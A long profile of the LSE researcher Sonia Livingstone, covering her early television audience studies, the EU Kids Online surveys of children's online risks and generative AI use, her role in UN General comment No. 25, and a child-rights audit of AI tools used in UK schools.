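# Sonia Livingstone: career, research on children online, and views on AI and age bans

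## Who is Sonia Livingstone, and how did she come to study children online?

Sonia Livingstone is a British social psychologist who studies how people use and interpret media. For more than twenty years her main subject has been children and the internet. She is a professor at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), in its media and communications department. She also directs the Digital Futures for Children centre, which LSE runs with the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for digital services designed with children in mind. She sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to LSE, her recent projects include young people's mental health, families' use of digital platforms, and age assurance (the ways a service can check its users' ages).

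Livingstone came to study children online through earlier research on soap opera. She studied psychology at University College London from 1979 to 1982. She told an oral history project in *Interview with Sonia Livingstone* (2022) that she chose the subject because it allowed both scientific and arts approaches. For her doctorate, she wanted to find out why the public so readily accepts genetic explanations of the differences between men and women, but nobody would fund it. She instead went to Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology to work on a television project about which she knew very little. The Economic and Social Research Council, which funds social science in the UK, funded her through a grant linked to the Independent Broadcasting Authority, then the regulator of commercial television.

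Her supervisor, the well-known social psychologist Michael Argyle, thought soap opera a bizarre choice of subject but let her pursue it. Livingstone chose it because soap opera had a reputation as trash for housewives, and she wanted to take seriously the meanings that ordinary viewers, many of them women, found in it. She submitted her thesis, *Social Knowledge and Programme Structure in Representations of Television Characters*, in 1987.

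Psychologists in Britain were meanwhile redefining their field as an experimental science, and by her account many social psychologists felt unwelcome and left for sociology, cultural studies or media studies. She was one of them, and for years she did not call herself a psychologist. She has used surveys and interviews throughout her career but hardly ever experiments.

### What audiences make of television

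Much of the early research on television examined its effects on people. In the psychologist Albert Bandura's classic "Bobo doll" experiments of the 1960s, children watched a film of an adult hitting an inflatable doll, and those who saw the aggression rewarded were more likely to copy it in the playroom afterwards. In *Media Audiences, Interpreters, Users* (2003), a course text for the Open University, Livingstone accepted that laboratory studies of this kind produce fairly consistent results. The problem she saw was that the effects shrank or vanished when researchers tried similar tests in nurseries and other ordinary settings. She did not think the evidence settled whether this was because the field studies were badly controlled or because the laboratory was too unlike daily life.

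Livingstone joined the tradition of audience research. Elihu Katz, a founder of the field and later one of her mentors, had proposed asking what people do with the media. Researchers who take this approach assume that audiences vary, that a programme's meaning depends partly on how viewers interpret it, and that the consequences of watching depend on the social setting. They accept that media have effects, and Livingstone remarked that few people would bother to study media if they thought there were none. But researchers need to know how viewers understood a programme before they can know which effect to look for.

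Her own early studies tried to measure that understanding. *The Implicit Representation of Characters in Dallas* (1987) examined how viewers pictured the characters in *Dallas*, an American serial about an oil family. Livingstone used multidimensional scaling, which turns judgements of similarity into a map where characters whom viewers see as alike lie close together. Two dimensions were enough to capture how viewers pictured the cast, and a second study using a different method reproduced the map.

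The clearest example is *Interpreting Television Narrative* (1990), for which she questioned 66 regular viewers of the British soap *Coronation Street* about a story that had run for several months. Susan Barlow, aged 21, falls in love with Mike Baldwin, a factory owner about twenty years older who once had an affair with her stepmother. Susan's father, Ken, opposes the marriage, comes to blows with Mike, and relents on the morning of the wedding. Viewers could see this as love overcoming prejudice or as a sensible father failing to rescue a naive daughter. Just as the couple left on their honeymoon, Livingstone asked the viewers how far they agreed with 30 statements about the story, and how much they liked, resembled and sympathised with each main character. She then used cluster analysis, which sorts people by the similarity of their answers, and found four groups of viewers.

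| Camp | Viewers | How they read the story |
|---|---|---|
| Cynics | 12 | Ken was right, and the couple do not really love each other |
| Negotiated cynics | 9 | Much the same, but with doubts about Ken and more patience with Susan |
| Negotiated romantics | 25 | The couple are in love, but idealise each other and will have problems |
| Romantics | 20 | Ken was possessive and vindictive, and the marriage will last |

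Viewers' age made no difference to whether they sided with Susan or Ken. Sex made some difference, but the pattern was inconsistent. Seven of the twelve cynics were men, while eight of the nine negotiated cynics were women. Viewers' feelings about the characters distinguished the groups better, especially their feelings about Ken, whom only the cynics liked.

This makes effects harder to measure. Suppose researchers use a survey to test whether soap operas make people pessimistic about marriage, on the grounds that soap marriages usually fail. About two thirds of these viewers saw a love story with a happy ending, and the rest saw something closer to a warning. The average across both groups may show no effect, even if both changed.

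The study was small, and its subjects were committed fans, about half of them from the Oxford department's own panel of volunteers. Livingstone acknowledged that she could only infer, not demonstrate, that viewers' feelings about Ken shaped how they read the plot. When she reran the clustering from a random starting point, only 65% of viewers fell into the same groups as before, with one group accounting for most of the disagreement. The finding that opinion was spread between two poles therefore seems more reliable than the exact number of groups. She gathered this line of work into *Making Sense of Television* (1990).

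The approach also has a limitation, which Livingstone presented to her Open University students through a reading by the media scholar Ellen Seiter. Seiter had spent months observing a nursery school where boys sang the *Flintstones* theme while refusing to tidy up. She could describe in some detail what singing it did for them socially, but she conceded that such observation can do little to confirm or refute the claim that television makes children violent.

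### Posts, honours and books

After Oxford, Livingstone spent a year covering the teaching of Roger Silverstone, a media sociologist at Brunel University, and worried that someone would ask her to lecture on Marx, Weber and Durkheim. She moved to LSE's Department of Social Psychology in 1990. Her own account and a curriculum vitae from Academia Europaea, the European academy that elected her in 2016, both place her at LSE from that year, although the academy's page *Sonia Livingstone* lists her as a lecturer there only from 1993. She became a senior lecturer in 1997 and a full professor in 1999.

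In 1993 she started LSE's master's degree in media and communications with two colleagues from the Government Department, Tom Nossiter and Rosie Gosling. The school gave it no resources. Livingstone (2023) compared the work to making stone soup, since she filled the main theory course with anyone she could persuade to lecture, including sociologists, a lawyer, an anthropologist and specialists in international relations. LSE had second thoughts and tried to close the programme before it opened. But students applied in good numbers from the start, and in 1998 Silverstone arrived as the school's first professor of media and communications. In 2003 LSE created a separate department, its first new one in about forty years. Silverstone was its first head, and Livingstone later headed it too.

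In 2007–08 she was president of the International Communication Association, the main international body for scholars in her field. She received an OBE, a British state honour, in the 2014 New Year Honours "for services to children and child internet safety". The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected her a fellow in 2018. In 2019 Academia Europaea awarded her its Erasmus Medal for her contribution to European culture and scientific achievement. She holds six honorary doctorates.

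LSE currently credits her with 23 books. Older profiles give lower counts, with 20 on an earlier LSE page and 21 in Digital Youth's *Professor Sonia Livingstone*. LSE lists the newest, *Is the Internet Good for Children*, as forthcoming from Polity in autumn 2026.

### From viewers to children

Livingstone's move to studying children began with two officials at the Broadcasting Standards Council, a British watchdog. Around the end of the 1980s, they decided that *Television and the Child* needed a successor. Hilde Himmelweit, a social psychologist at LSE, had published this large study of television's effects on British children with her colleagues in 1958. Television was still spreading then, so her team could compare children who had a set at home with children who did not, and could study some children before and after their families got one. They found that television displaced some reading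 and did little harm to schoolwork, and they found no increase in aggression. The officials took years to find money for a new study. Jay Blumler, who had examined Livingstone's doctorate, helped to bring the Council and LSE together.

The result was a survey and interview project on children and young people aged 6 to 17, with parallel studies in eleven other European countries. Livingstone and Bovill (1999) described the British part in *Young People, New Media*. They tried to set aside public anxieties about "children" and "new media" and begin with the views of young people and their families before turning to policy. They also treated media as an environment in which children live, alongside friends, school, bedrooms and streets. This applied the soap-opera argument on a larger scale, since what a computer means to a child depends on what else is in the child's life.

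It also made them careful about blaming new technology. Since the 1950s, British children had come to walk to school less and play outside less freely, more of their parents had divorced, and more of their mothers had paid jobs. Livingstone and Bovill thought the significant changes in childhood were often only indirectly connected with new technology. The BBC, ITV, British Telecom and the Advertising Association were among the funders and had seats on the steering committee, and all of them had an interest in how the public saw children's media use. The report became the basis of a book, *Young People and New Media* (2002).

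### UK Children Go Online

Livingstone's next large project, UK Children Go Online, studied the internet, by then the new medium. It surveyed 1,511 people aged 9 to 19 in their homes in early 2004, along with 906 parents of those under 18. Interviewers talked to each young person for about 40 minutes and left the sensitive questions for them to answer privately on a computer. Before and after the survey, the team ran 27 group or paired interviews, visited nine families, and consulted a panel of children in a closed online chat room.

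The original plan set aside 500 survey places for children who did not use the internet. *UK Children Go Online*, Livingstone's closing report to the funder, explains that the team dropped this plan because there were too few such children by the time it commissioned the survey. Only 3% of the final sample did not use the internet. The team could no longer make Himmelweit's comparison between children with and without the new medium, so it compared lighter and heavier users instead.

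*UK Children Go Online* (Livingstone and Bober, 2005) reported that 75% of the sample had gone online from a computer at home, but the figure was 88% for middle-class children and only 61% for working-class children. Among those who used the internet at least weekly, 57% had come across pornography online, mostly by accident through pop-up adverts, junk mail or a misdirected search. When asked how they felt about it, 54% said it had not bothered them, while 14% had not liked it. While 46% had given personal information to someone they met online, only 8% had met an online acquaintance in person. Nearly all of those had told a friend or parent, and they usually took a friend along.

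Parents knew little about this. Among regular users, 31% had received unwanted sexual comments, but 7% of parents knew their child had. For nasty comments, the figures were 33% and 4%. The young people's figures include 18- and 19-year-olds, whose parents the survey excluded, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap. Among home users aged 12 to 19, 63% had taken some step to hide their online activity from their parents.

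Young people who did more online, and did it more skilfully, met more opportunities and more risks, and this finding shaped Livingstone's later work. The skilled ones were more likely to be able to cope. A survey taken at one moment cannot show why opportunities and risks rose together, and spending more time online may by itself bring more of both. Whatever the cause, a rule that keeps children away from the risks is likely to keep them away from the benefits too. Livingstone and Bober concluded that the risks did not justify a moral panic or serious restrictions on children's use, but they called for action by government, schools, industry and parents. The survey had mostly counted encounters with risk, and they listed the extent of actual harm among the questions for future research.

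Livingstone used her older methods in the project. She had used cluster analysis to sort the *Coronation Street* audience, and now used it to sort teenagers into "interactors", the civic-minded and the disengaged. She also interviewed the producers of websites meant to draw young people into politics and compared their intentions with what teenagers made of the sites, much as she might have compared a script with its viewers' interpretations. The producers believed they were giving young people a say, but the teenagers doubted that anyone was listening.

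### Towards children's rights

By now, journalists, charities and ministries had started asking Livingstone questions, typically ones like what age a child should be to have a mobile phone. She thought this was the wrong question, since no journal article will ever contain the answer, but every parent was asking it and she felt obliged to reply with what research could offer. She had long resisted saying how things ought to be, but advising on laws and regulations made that harder, and she took her standard from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC).

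The UNCRC is a treaty that sets out the rights of everyone under 18. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1989, and nearly every country has since ratified it. It includes rights to education and health care, to privacy, and to protection from violence and exploitation. It also gives children rights to take part in the world around them, through access to information, freedom of expression and a hearing in decisions that affect them. States that ratify the treaty report on their progress to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which also publishes "general comments" that explain how the treaty applies to particular areas of life. Livingstone helped to draft General comment No. 25, on the digital environment, which the Committee published in 2021.

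## What has her research found about children's lives online?

In 2006, a year after *UK Children Go Online* came out, Livingstone founded EU Kids Online, a research network that studies the same questions across Europe. In its first phase, the network mainly reviewed existing research. Teams in 21 countries assessed about 400 studies, according to the IT University of Copenhagen, and looked for gaps. The network grew to 25 countries for its first joint survey in 2010 and to 33 from 2011. EU Kids Online's *About the project* now lists 34.

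Each country has its own research team under a national coordinator. The teams share a questionnaire and methodological standards, so answers from different countries are roughly comparable. The European Commission paid for the work until 2014. Each team now has to find its own money, which partly determines which countries take part. In the latest wave, the UK and Germany contributed interviews but no survey.

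Elisabeth Staksrud, a media researcher at the University of Oslo, now coordinates the network. Livingstone helped design the 2025 questionnaire and the interview guide, led the British interviews, and wrote the main survey report with six co-authors.

The 2010 survey remains the network's most thorough in method. Interviewers visited 25,142 internet users aged 9 to 16 in their homes and also questioned one parent of each. The survey used a stratified random sample, drawn at random from within separate groups of the population. In 2025 the teams worked mainly through schools, aiming for at least 1,000 children per country from at least 50 schools, though the samples included only 682 children aged 9 to 16 in Ireland and 232 in Malta.

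### Risk and harm

Livingstone's research is based on a distinction between risk and harm. A child who sees a violent video has encountered a risk, but may or may not be harmed by it. The pornography findings in *UK Children Go Online* had already suggested that exposure to a risk often causes no harm.

EU Kids Online turned this into a model. A child's use of the internet leads to particular activities, some activities bring risks, and a risk ends in either harm or coping. The child's age and psychology, parents, school and friends, and national conditions such as regulation and the education system can all affect these steps. Researchers can look to these factors for an explanation when two children meet the same risk and only one is harmed.

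The network's newest figures show the gap between risk and harm. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries for a comparative study published in September. Three in ten met hateful messages at least once a month, while 23% said that something online had bothered or upset them in the past month. Even if all the children who were upset also regularly saw hateful messages, about 7% of children would have seen such messages regularly without being upset by anything online that month. The true share is probably higher, because children also get upset about other things.

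The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask about harm. Marie Jaron Bedrosova, a member of the Czech team, said in *Hateful comments, losing control over AI and data privacy*, a press release from her research group, IRTIS at Masaryk University, that most children feel upset by the hateful messages they see. Children therefore seem to report more distress when asked about one kind of content than when asked a general question about the past month. She also found indifference worrying, because it may mean that children have come to see hatred as normal. If she is right, asking children whether they were upset misses some of the harm.

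### Why opportunities and risks rise together

Livingstone's other central claim is that children who do more online have more good and bad experiences there. She and Magdalena Bober had found this pattern in Britain, and the network used the 2010 survey to look for it in 25 countries.

EU Kids Online (2012) found that children whose parents restricted their internet use met fewer risks, but also had fewer opportunities and weaker skills. Children whose parents talked to them about the internet and took an interest in what they did there also met fewer risks, and they came to less harm, did more online and had better skills.

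So risk and activity do not always rise together. Parental involvement went with less risk and more activity, which is why Livingstone has long preferred it to restriction. European parents seem to be moving the other way. In the 2026 study, half of children said their parents talked to them about what they did online, down from 66% in the network's previous survey, published in 2020. Lampert and O'Neill, two members of the network, report in their article *Was bedeutet es heute wirklich, mit dem Internet aufzuwachsen?* (2026) that parents' tracking of apps or content rose from 21% to 40% over the same period, and filtering from 22% to 38%.

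### The 4Cs and the case against "screen time"

Lists of online dangers tend to grow with every new app. Livingstone and her LSE colleague Mariya Stoilova sort them by the child's position in what happens, under four headings known as the 4Cs:

- **Content:** the child sees something potentially harmful, such as violent images or advice on extreme dieting.
- **Contact:** someone, usually an adult, approaches the child in a harmful way, as in grooming.
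- **Conduct:** the child takes part in harmful behaviour among peers, such as bullying, as victim, perpetrator or witness.
- **Contract:** a company exploits the child commercially, for instance through unfair terms or the use of personal data.

The network's early work included only the first three. The fourth covers risks that come from a service's ordinary business, even when every user behaves well. According to EU Kids Online's *News*, the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors online acknowledge the 4Cs.

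Contract risks are also the hardest to survey because children cannot see a company pass on their data, whereas they can remember a nasty message. Researchers therefore have to ask about worry and trust. In the 2026 study, half of children worried that companies used their personal information for targeted advertising, and only 30% trusted companies to protect their privacy.

Livingstone objects to "screen time" for a related reason. Counting hours treats very different activities the same, such as an hour's video call with a grandmother and an hour of videos about self-harm. In a 2016 policy brief, she and Alicia Blum-Ross advised parents to ask about context (where, when and how a child uses a device), content, and connections (whether the use helps or hinders relationships).

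The 2026 study follows this approach by measuring when children use screens. Lampert and O'Neill report that 52% use them before school, 81% after school and 68% before bedtime, while 29% use them after bedtime daily or almost daily and 18% during the night. A daily total would not identify the children who use screens during the night and risk losing sleep.

The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, charted data in *Children's worries* showing that 63% of children worried about using screens too much, although most of these worried only a little. Hours online are generally a poor measure of harm, but they still matter when they displace sleep or something else a child needs.

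### How children use generative AI

The first report from the new survey covered generative AI (GenAI), systems such as chatbots that produce text, images, sound or video on request. EU Kids Online (2026) published it in February, using answers from 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. The network also interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries with the Digital Futures for Children centre.

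In the month before the survey, 72% of the children had used GenAI. Use rose with age, from 45% of 9- and 10-year-olds to 86% of 15- and 16-year-olds. It varied even more by country, from 40% in Ireland and 47% in Spain to 94% in Austria and 100% in the Czech Republic.

The Czech figure needs some caution because it is 100% in every age group, including children of nine and ten. The network's percentages exclude anyone who skipped the question or answered "don't know", which may have removed some non-users. The Czech team stands by the result. Without the Czech data, the average would fall by only about two points. The network weighted all countries equally except Malta, so 72% describes the average country better than it describes the average European child.

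The network asked all the children what they had used GenAI for in the past month.

| Use | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise or explain a longer text | 35% | Finland, 15% | Belgium, 59% |
| Write essays or stories for school | 33% | Finland, 14% | Belgium, 48% |
| Get recommendations | 25% | Malta, 10% | Serbia, 40% |
| Create images or videos | 16% | Malta, 6% | Portugal, 24% |
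| Get advice on health or fitness | 15% | Malta, 4% | Portugal, 23% |
| Talk about worries and get advice | 15% | Ireland, 3% | Italy, 24% |
| Create deepfakes | 4% | Ireland, 0% | Croatia, 9% |

Another 29% chose "something else". Children used GenAI for an average of only 1.4 of the listed purposes, and even the oldest group averaged about two.

In the interviews, Serena, a 17-year-old Italian, called ChatGPT "basically my new Google". Other teenagers compared it to a private tutor who was always available. Many had not chosen to start using GenAI. Katarina, a 15-year-old from Serbia, first came across it when a chatbot appeared in her Snapchat app after an update, and she found it strange not to know whom she was writing to. Some turned to chatbots for company when they were bored, lonely or worried. Speakers of smaller languages often switched to English because they got better answers,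 which put children with weak English at a disadvantage.

Across countries, teenagers' most common worry was that relying on GenAI made them lazy and left them unable to do the work alone. Many had also noticed it making mistakes, especially in mathematics, and the more skilled ones checked its answers elsewhere. In the survey, 36% of children agreed that they worried about fake pictures and untrue stories made with new technology, while 41% disagreed. The network also asked GenAI users in four countries how the technology would affect their lives over the next ten years. Only 6% expected a mostly negative effect, and 43% did not know or had no opinion.

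The interviewers recruited only teenagers who had used GenAI, so the interviews reveal little about those who avoid it. The survey included non-users, and in the five countries where the network asked for their reasons, 45% said they were not interested and 43% said they had not needed it. Very few cited a ban at home or at school.

Livingstone warned in LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) that AI could deepen existing inequalities. The survey supports her only weakly on family income. Among children who rated their family's social and economic position as low, 70% used GenAI, against 75% of those who rated it as high, and in Finland the poorer children used it more. Children may differ more in what they can do with GenAI than in whether they use it, and a question about past use cannot measure what they can do.

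### The 2026 comparative study

The September study covers children's online lives more broadly. It found that children mainly use smartphones to go online, and 87% do so every day, up from 80% in the previous survey. More than a quarter of 10-year-olds and about three quarters of 15- and 16-year-olds go online several times a day. Girls use smartphones slightly more often than boys.

Children mostly use the internet for entertainment and to talk to friends, which 78% do daily or almost daily. Around two thirds use AI regularly. This is a little lower than the share in February's report, but the September study covers different ages and more countries, so the difference does not show a decline.

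Far fewer children make things or take part in public life. 13% regularly create or edit digital content, 5% join public discussions of issues they care about, and 3% support campaigns or petitions. The network calls this a "ladder of opportunities", in which most children reach the lower rungs of chat and entertainment and few climb further. Children are fairly confident about operating devices and communicating, but weaker at judging information, understanding how algorithms determine what they see, and creating content.

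Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hate speech, loss of control over AI and privacy* reports that in the Italian part of the survey, 46% of better-off children said they could check whether information online was true, compared with 34% of poorer children. The figures were 50% for boys and 38% for girls. The children were rating their own ability, and boys may simply be more confident.

Harmful content is common. Across the 19 countries, 40% of children had come across gory or violent images, 39% content about ways to be very thin, 37% content about hurting oneself and 25% content about suicide. 60% of girls and 55% of boys had seen hateful messages at some point. The share of children who saw them monthly ranged from 15% in Ireland to 40% in Serbia.

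Irish children had the lowest exposure to hateful messages and, in the February report, the lowest use of GenAI, yet they worried most about AI. According to IRTIS, 57% feared its effect on the environment and 55% feared it might escape human control, compared with 41% for each fear across all the countries. National debate may shape children's fears as much as their own experience does.

Only 48% of the children said they felt safe online. Girls and the youngest children felt least safe, and Lampert and O'Neill report that poorer children were also at a disadvantage. Lisbon Council's *Perception of safety and communication online*, which uses data from the network's separate report on age bans, shows that 61% said they knew how to react when someone behaved badly towards them online, so knowing what to do is evidently not enough to make children feel safe.

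The share of children who had been upset by something online in the past month rose from 7% in the previous survey to 23% in the current one, the most striking change. Livingstone called this a sharp rise and argued for better protection, since children also gain a great deal from being online. A threefold increase is hard to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain because the two surveys covered partly different countries. Her comparison of children's sense of safety is less reliable. She compared the current 48% with the 65% who said in the earlier survey that they "always or often" felt safe, but the two surveys seem to have offered different answer options.

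### Beyond Europe

Most of the world's children live outside the rich countries where researchers had done nearly all of this work. Livingstone and UNICEF's research office set up Global Kids Online to adapt the European questionnaire for use elsewhere. The project's *EU Kids Online* (2016) lists the European network as a partner. As in Europe, national teams run the surveys, and researchers have used the results to test ideas that began there. In 2019, for example, Livingstone and colleagues tested whether the ladder of opportunities applied in Bulgaria, Chile and South Africa.

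The project grew out of a concern that policymakers treated internet users as adults. In 2015, Livingstone, John Carr and Jasmina Byrne estimated that one internet user in three was under 18. They inferred this from population figures and patchy national data on who was online, because nobody had counted child users worldwide. Children then made up a little under a third of the world's population, so the estimate implies that a child was about as likely as an adult to be online.

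The figure of one in three may have been too high for 2015. Babies and toddlers count as children but seldom used the internet, and children make up the largest share of the population in the poorest countries, where internet access was least common. But teenagers in many countries went online more than adults did. One in three is best read as a rough estimate, though even one in four would have supported the argument that services and laws should take children into account.

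### What the surveys cannot show

Like *UK Children Go Online*, the network's large surveys each question children at a single point in time, so they cannot establish cause. EU Kids Online wrote that parental restriction "reduces" risks, opportunities and skills, which is a stronger claim than such data can support. Restriction may have that effect, but parents may also restrict children who are less skilled to begin with, or relax the rules for those who cope well. The link between parental conversation and lower harm may likewise exist because children who cope well find it easier to talk.

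The surveys also depend on what children remember and are willing to admit. Letting them answer sensitive questions privately helps, but children may not notice some harms, and other harms may take years to appear.

Surveying children in schools instead of at home has made comparisons with 2010 harder. A school survey misses children who are absent, and it needs the school's consent. In several countries, head teachers were reluctant to admit researchers to the youngest classes because they feared complaints from parents. Researchers in Belgium and Finland could not cover the full age range. February's averages for 9- and 10-year-olds are therefore based on fewer children and fewer countries than those for older children.

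Studies that follow the same children over time can show whether distress comes before or after a change in internet use. They can also show whether a child's wellbeing falls in weeks when that child is online more, which a comparison between different children cannot. Livingstone works on adolescent mental health, but her main findings about risk and opportunity do not come from such studies. The Czech team in the EU Kids Online network has studied wellbeing more extensively, with 15 studies over six years. According to the network's summary, the effects of technology varied with the child, the activity and the aspect of wellbeing. That supports Livingstone's case against counting hours. It also means an average effect close to zero could hide some children who benefit and others who are badly hurt, as with the *Coronation Street* audience.

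## How has she turned research into rules and guidance?

Livingstone has advised public bodies for about twenty years. One of the earliest items on LSE's list of her policy work is a 2006 review of research on food advertising to children, which she prepared for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Her part in a few documents is clear, though outsiders can rarely tell which of an adviser's points officials used.

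In 2008, a Home Office task force issued good practice guidance for social networking sites. Livingstone contributed to the main text and wrote one of the appendices. The guidance had no legal force. The UK Council for Child Internet Safety, which brought together government, companies and charities, revised and reissued it in 2010. According to her profile for ICP 2020, a psychology congress, Livingstone sat on the Council's executive board.

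She was also special adviser to the House of Lords communications committee for its 2016–17 inquiry into children and the internet. Special advisers provide expertise, but the peers decide what to recommend. *Growing up with the Internet* (2017), the committee's report, proposed that digital literacy should be a fourth pillar of education alongside reading, writing and mathematics.

Her work for UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, focused more on research than regulation. In 2013, she and Monica Bulger recommended how UNICEF should study children's rights in the digital age, and Global Kids Online followed. LSE says she has also advised the Council of Europe, the European Commission and the OECD.

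### General comment No. 25

The UNCRC dates from 1989, the year Tim Berners-Lee first proposed the World Wide Web, and it doesn't mention the internet. Governments had to work out for themselves what a child's right to privacy or information meant on a phone. In 2017, Livingstone wrote *The Case for a UNCRC General Comment on Children's Rights and Digital Media* for the Children's Commissioner for England. Her co-authors were Gerison Lansdown, an independent consultant on children's rights, and Amanda Third of Western Sydney University. They wanted the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child to issue official guidance on how children's rights apply to digital media.

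The Committee took up the idea and invited the 5Rights Foundation to help. Beeban Kidron, a film director who became a member of the House of Lords, had started 5Rights as a campaign in 2012, and it became a foundation in 2018. 5Rights Foundation's *Our Rights in a digital world* credits Livingstone with leading the drafting of the general comment, which went through several versions. Lansdown and Third, who had argued for the comment with her, joined her on the steering group, as did Kidron and Jutta Croll of the German foundation Stiftung Digitale Chancen.

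LSE describes Livingstone's role more modestly, saying she "supported the drafting". Both accounts can be right, because the Committee decided the final text and published it in its own name.

The group consulted governments and specialists in technology and children's rights. More than 700 children took part in a separate consultation, which Third and Moody wrote up in *Our Rights in the Digital World* with 24 contributors, including Livingstone and Kidron.

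The Committee adopted the general comment in 2021. It covers the whole of the treaty, from privacy and health to play and access to justice, and asks governments to do several things that would affect companies directly:

- make sure that businesses respect children's rights online, and prevent and remedy abuses
- ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes
- set standards for the technology that schools buy, so that it does not expose pupils to discrimination, misuse of their data or commercial exploitation
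- promote products that disabled children can use without adaptation, and involve those children in the design.

The Committee also said that governments may use filters and other safety measures that restrict children's freedom of expression only if those measures are lawful, necessary and proportionate. This fits Livingstone's survey finding that parents' restrictions were associated with fewer opportunities as well as fewer risks.

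The 5Rights Foundation's Digital Futures for Children centre calls the general comment "the authoritative statement in international law" of how states should apply the treaty online. That description is fair, but the comment is not enforceable. It only interprets the treaty, which binds the states that have ratified it. The Committee can question and criticise a government when it reviews the country's record, but it cannot fine a company or order a change in the law.

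Much therefore depends on national law. The UK ratified the treaty in 1991, and Scotland made it part of domestic law in 2024. The United States, where many of the largest technology companies are based, is the only UN member state that has not ratified it.

The general comment also gave Livingstone and 5Rights a common text to work from. 5Rights Foundation (2025) published a summary for children, written with the Digital Futures for Children centre and the UN Human Rights Office. It says digital services should support children's decisions and not trap them in endless scrolling or spending.

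### From rights to design

While the Committee was finishing the general comment, Livingstone and 5Rights began working out what it would mean for people who build digital services. The Digital Futures Commission ran for three years from November 2020. 5Rights paid for it, LSE gave support in kind, and Livingstone led the research. According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Introducing the Digital Futures Commission* (2020), the commissioners included people from the LEGO Group, the BBC's research department and the accountancy firm EY.

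In *Embedding children's rights in the digital environment*, Livingstone wrote that the Commission asked what "good" looks like for children in a digital world. Her surveys had mostly covered what children do online and what happens to them there. The new question put more responsibility on companies.

The Digital Futures Commission worked on play, education data (the information that schools and their suppliers collect about pupils) and guidance for designers. It published *A Panorama of Play* and a set of principles for play called Playful by Design. It also produced a blueprint for using education data in children's interests. Its guidance for designers became *Child Rights by Design*. To prepare that guidance, the Commission held 20 workshops with 143 children aged 8 to 14 at four schools in different cities.

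*Child Rights by Design* condenses the treaty into eleven principles: equity and diversity, best interests, consultation, age-appropriateness, responsibility, participation, privacy, safety, wellbeing, development and agency. A company that made its service safe by removing every feature that lets children speak to each other would do badly on participation. Designers are also meant to consult children while a product is still being developed, when changing it is cheaper.

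The principles cannot settle every conflict. For example, scanning private messages for signs of grooming may make children safer but leave them with less privacy, and a designer still has to decide which matters more. Companies also do not have to adopt the principles unless a law or regulator requires something similar.

### The Digital Futures for Children centre

In October 2023, 5Rights and LSE replaced the Commission with a permanent research centre. Nearly 400 people from 49 countries attended the online launch, according to 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights-LSE Research Centre to Shape Digital Futures for Children*. Livingstone became director and Kidron became chair. 5Rights and LSE's Department of Media and Communications fund the centre.

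Livingstone announced that the Centre would begin by recording changes companies had made for children in response to regulation. It would also examine what a child's "best interests" means online, start tracing the effects of General comment No. 25, and collect research that met set quality standards. At the launch, Jennifer Kaberi, founder of the Kenyan children's media organisation Mtoto News, warned that technology companies were exporting rich countries' business models to poorer ones and increasing inequality there. Kaberi later led the Kenyan part of the Centre's research on GenAI.

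### An audit of AI tools used in education

The Centre has since used children's rights to judge particular products. In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) examined five tools used in UK education. EdTech means digital products for teaching, learning or running a school, though two of the five began as other kinds of product. Character.AI lets people chat with invented or imitated characters, and Microsoft Copilot is an assistant built into office software. Grammarly corrects and suggests text. MagicSchool AI offers more than 80 tools for teachers and 50 for pupils, and Mind's Eye helps disabled people make pictures, for instance by moving their eyes.

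The researchers collected each company's claims, tried out the product, and read its privacy policy and terms. Where they could, they used Ghostery, a browser tool that reveals hidden trackers. They compared what they found with the treaty, the general comment and the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets data protection standards for services that children are likely to use. They made their first checks between December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August. They also consulted 16 specialists, including teachers, privacy engineers and an investor, and held a workshop with young people aged 14 to 21.

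They then gave each tool a verdict on 18 rights or groups of rights. Counting the verdicts gives the following totals.

| Tool | Supported | At risk | Not realised or infringed | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 0 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Grammarly | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| MagicSchool AI | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Mind's Eye | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

All five tools failed on privacy, on protection from commercial exploitation, on remedies when something goes wrong, and on telling children about their rights. The evidence on tracking is the most concrete, and others can repeat the checks. MagicSchool AI exposed children to commercial trackers by default, including some from advertisers on adult websites. When the researchers opened Copilot as a child user, it activated advertising trackers such as Google Ads.

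Mind's Eye did best, but it could hinder children as well as help them. In an earlier Scottish study, teenagers with complex needs told researchers that it helped them express who they were. But a child in the same study who was looking for the word "kick" kept getting "kill" or "kiss" instead, and lost enthusiasm.

For Character.AI, Atabey and colleagues relied more on a lawsuit, press investigations and users' reviews. They considered the risks serious, especially emotional dependence and harmful advice. But they noted that some children used the characters for creative writing or to prepare for difficult conversations, so excluding children would deprive some of them of these benefits.

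The most common verdict, 35 of the 90, was "too little evidence". All five tools received it on whether companies respect children's views. According to the summary, however, the companies largely excluded children's perspectives from design and evaluation, which is a stronger claim than the table makes and harder to defend.

The researchers also did not test whether pupils learned more with the tools. They reviewed the available studies and found few that could answer the question. Some independent evidence supported Grammarly as an aid for language learners, but its detector for AI-written text could lead teachers to distrust honest pupils. Nobody had a full list of the AI tools in British schools, so the researchers could not draw a representative sample. They chose tools for which they could find some evidence and called the results indicative.

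They recommended that public authorities publish a regularly updated list of approved products, and that each new tool be assessed for its effects on children's rights and data before a school introduces it. They also asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to refer explicitly to children's rights in its planned code for EdTech. Schools currently have to check products themselves, though few can inspect how a company's software handles data.

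### Children in Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand

The Digital Futures for Children centre's other large AI project of 2025 began with interviews from January to March. Researchers spoke to 15 GenAI users aged 13 to 17 in each of Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand. The centre chose them to include both sexes, different ages and family incomes, and users of different tools. Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey (2025) brought the results together in *Children's rights in the age of generative AI*.

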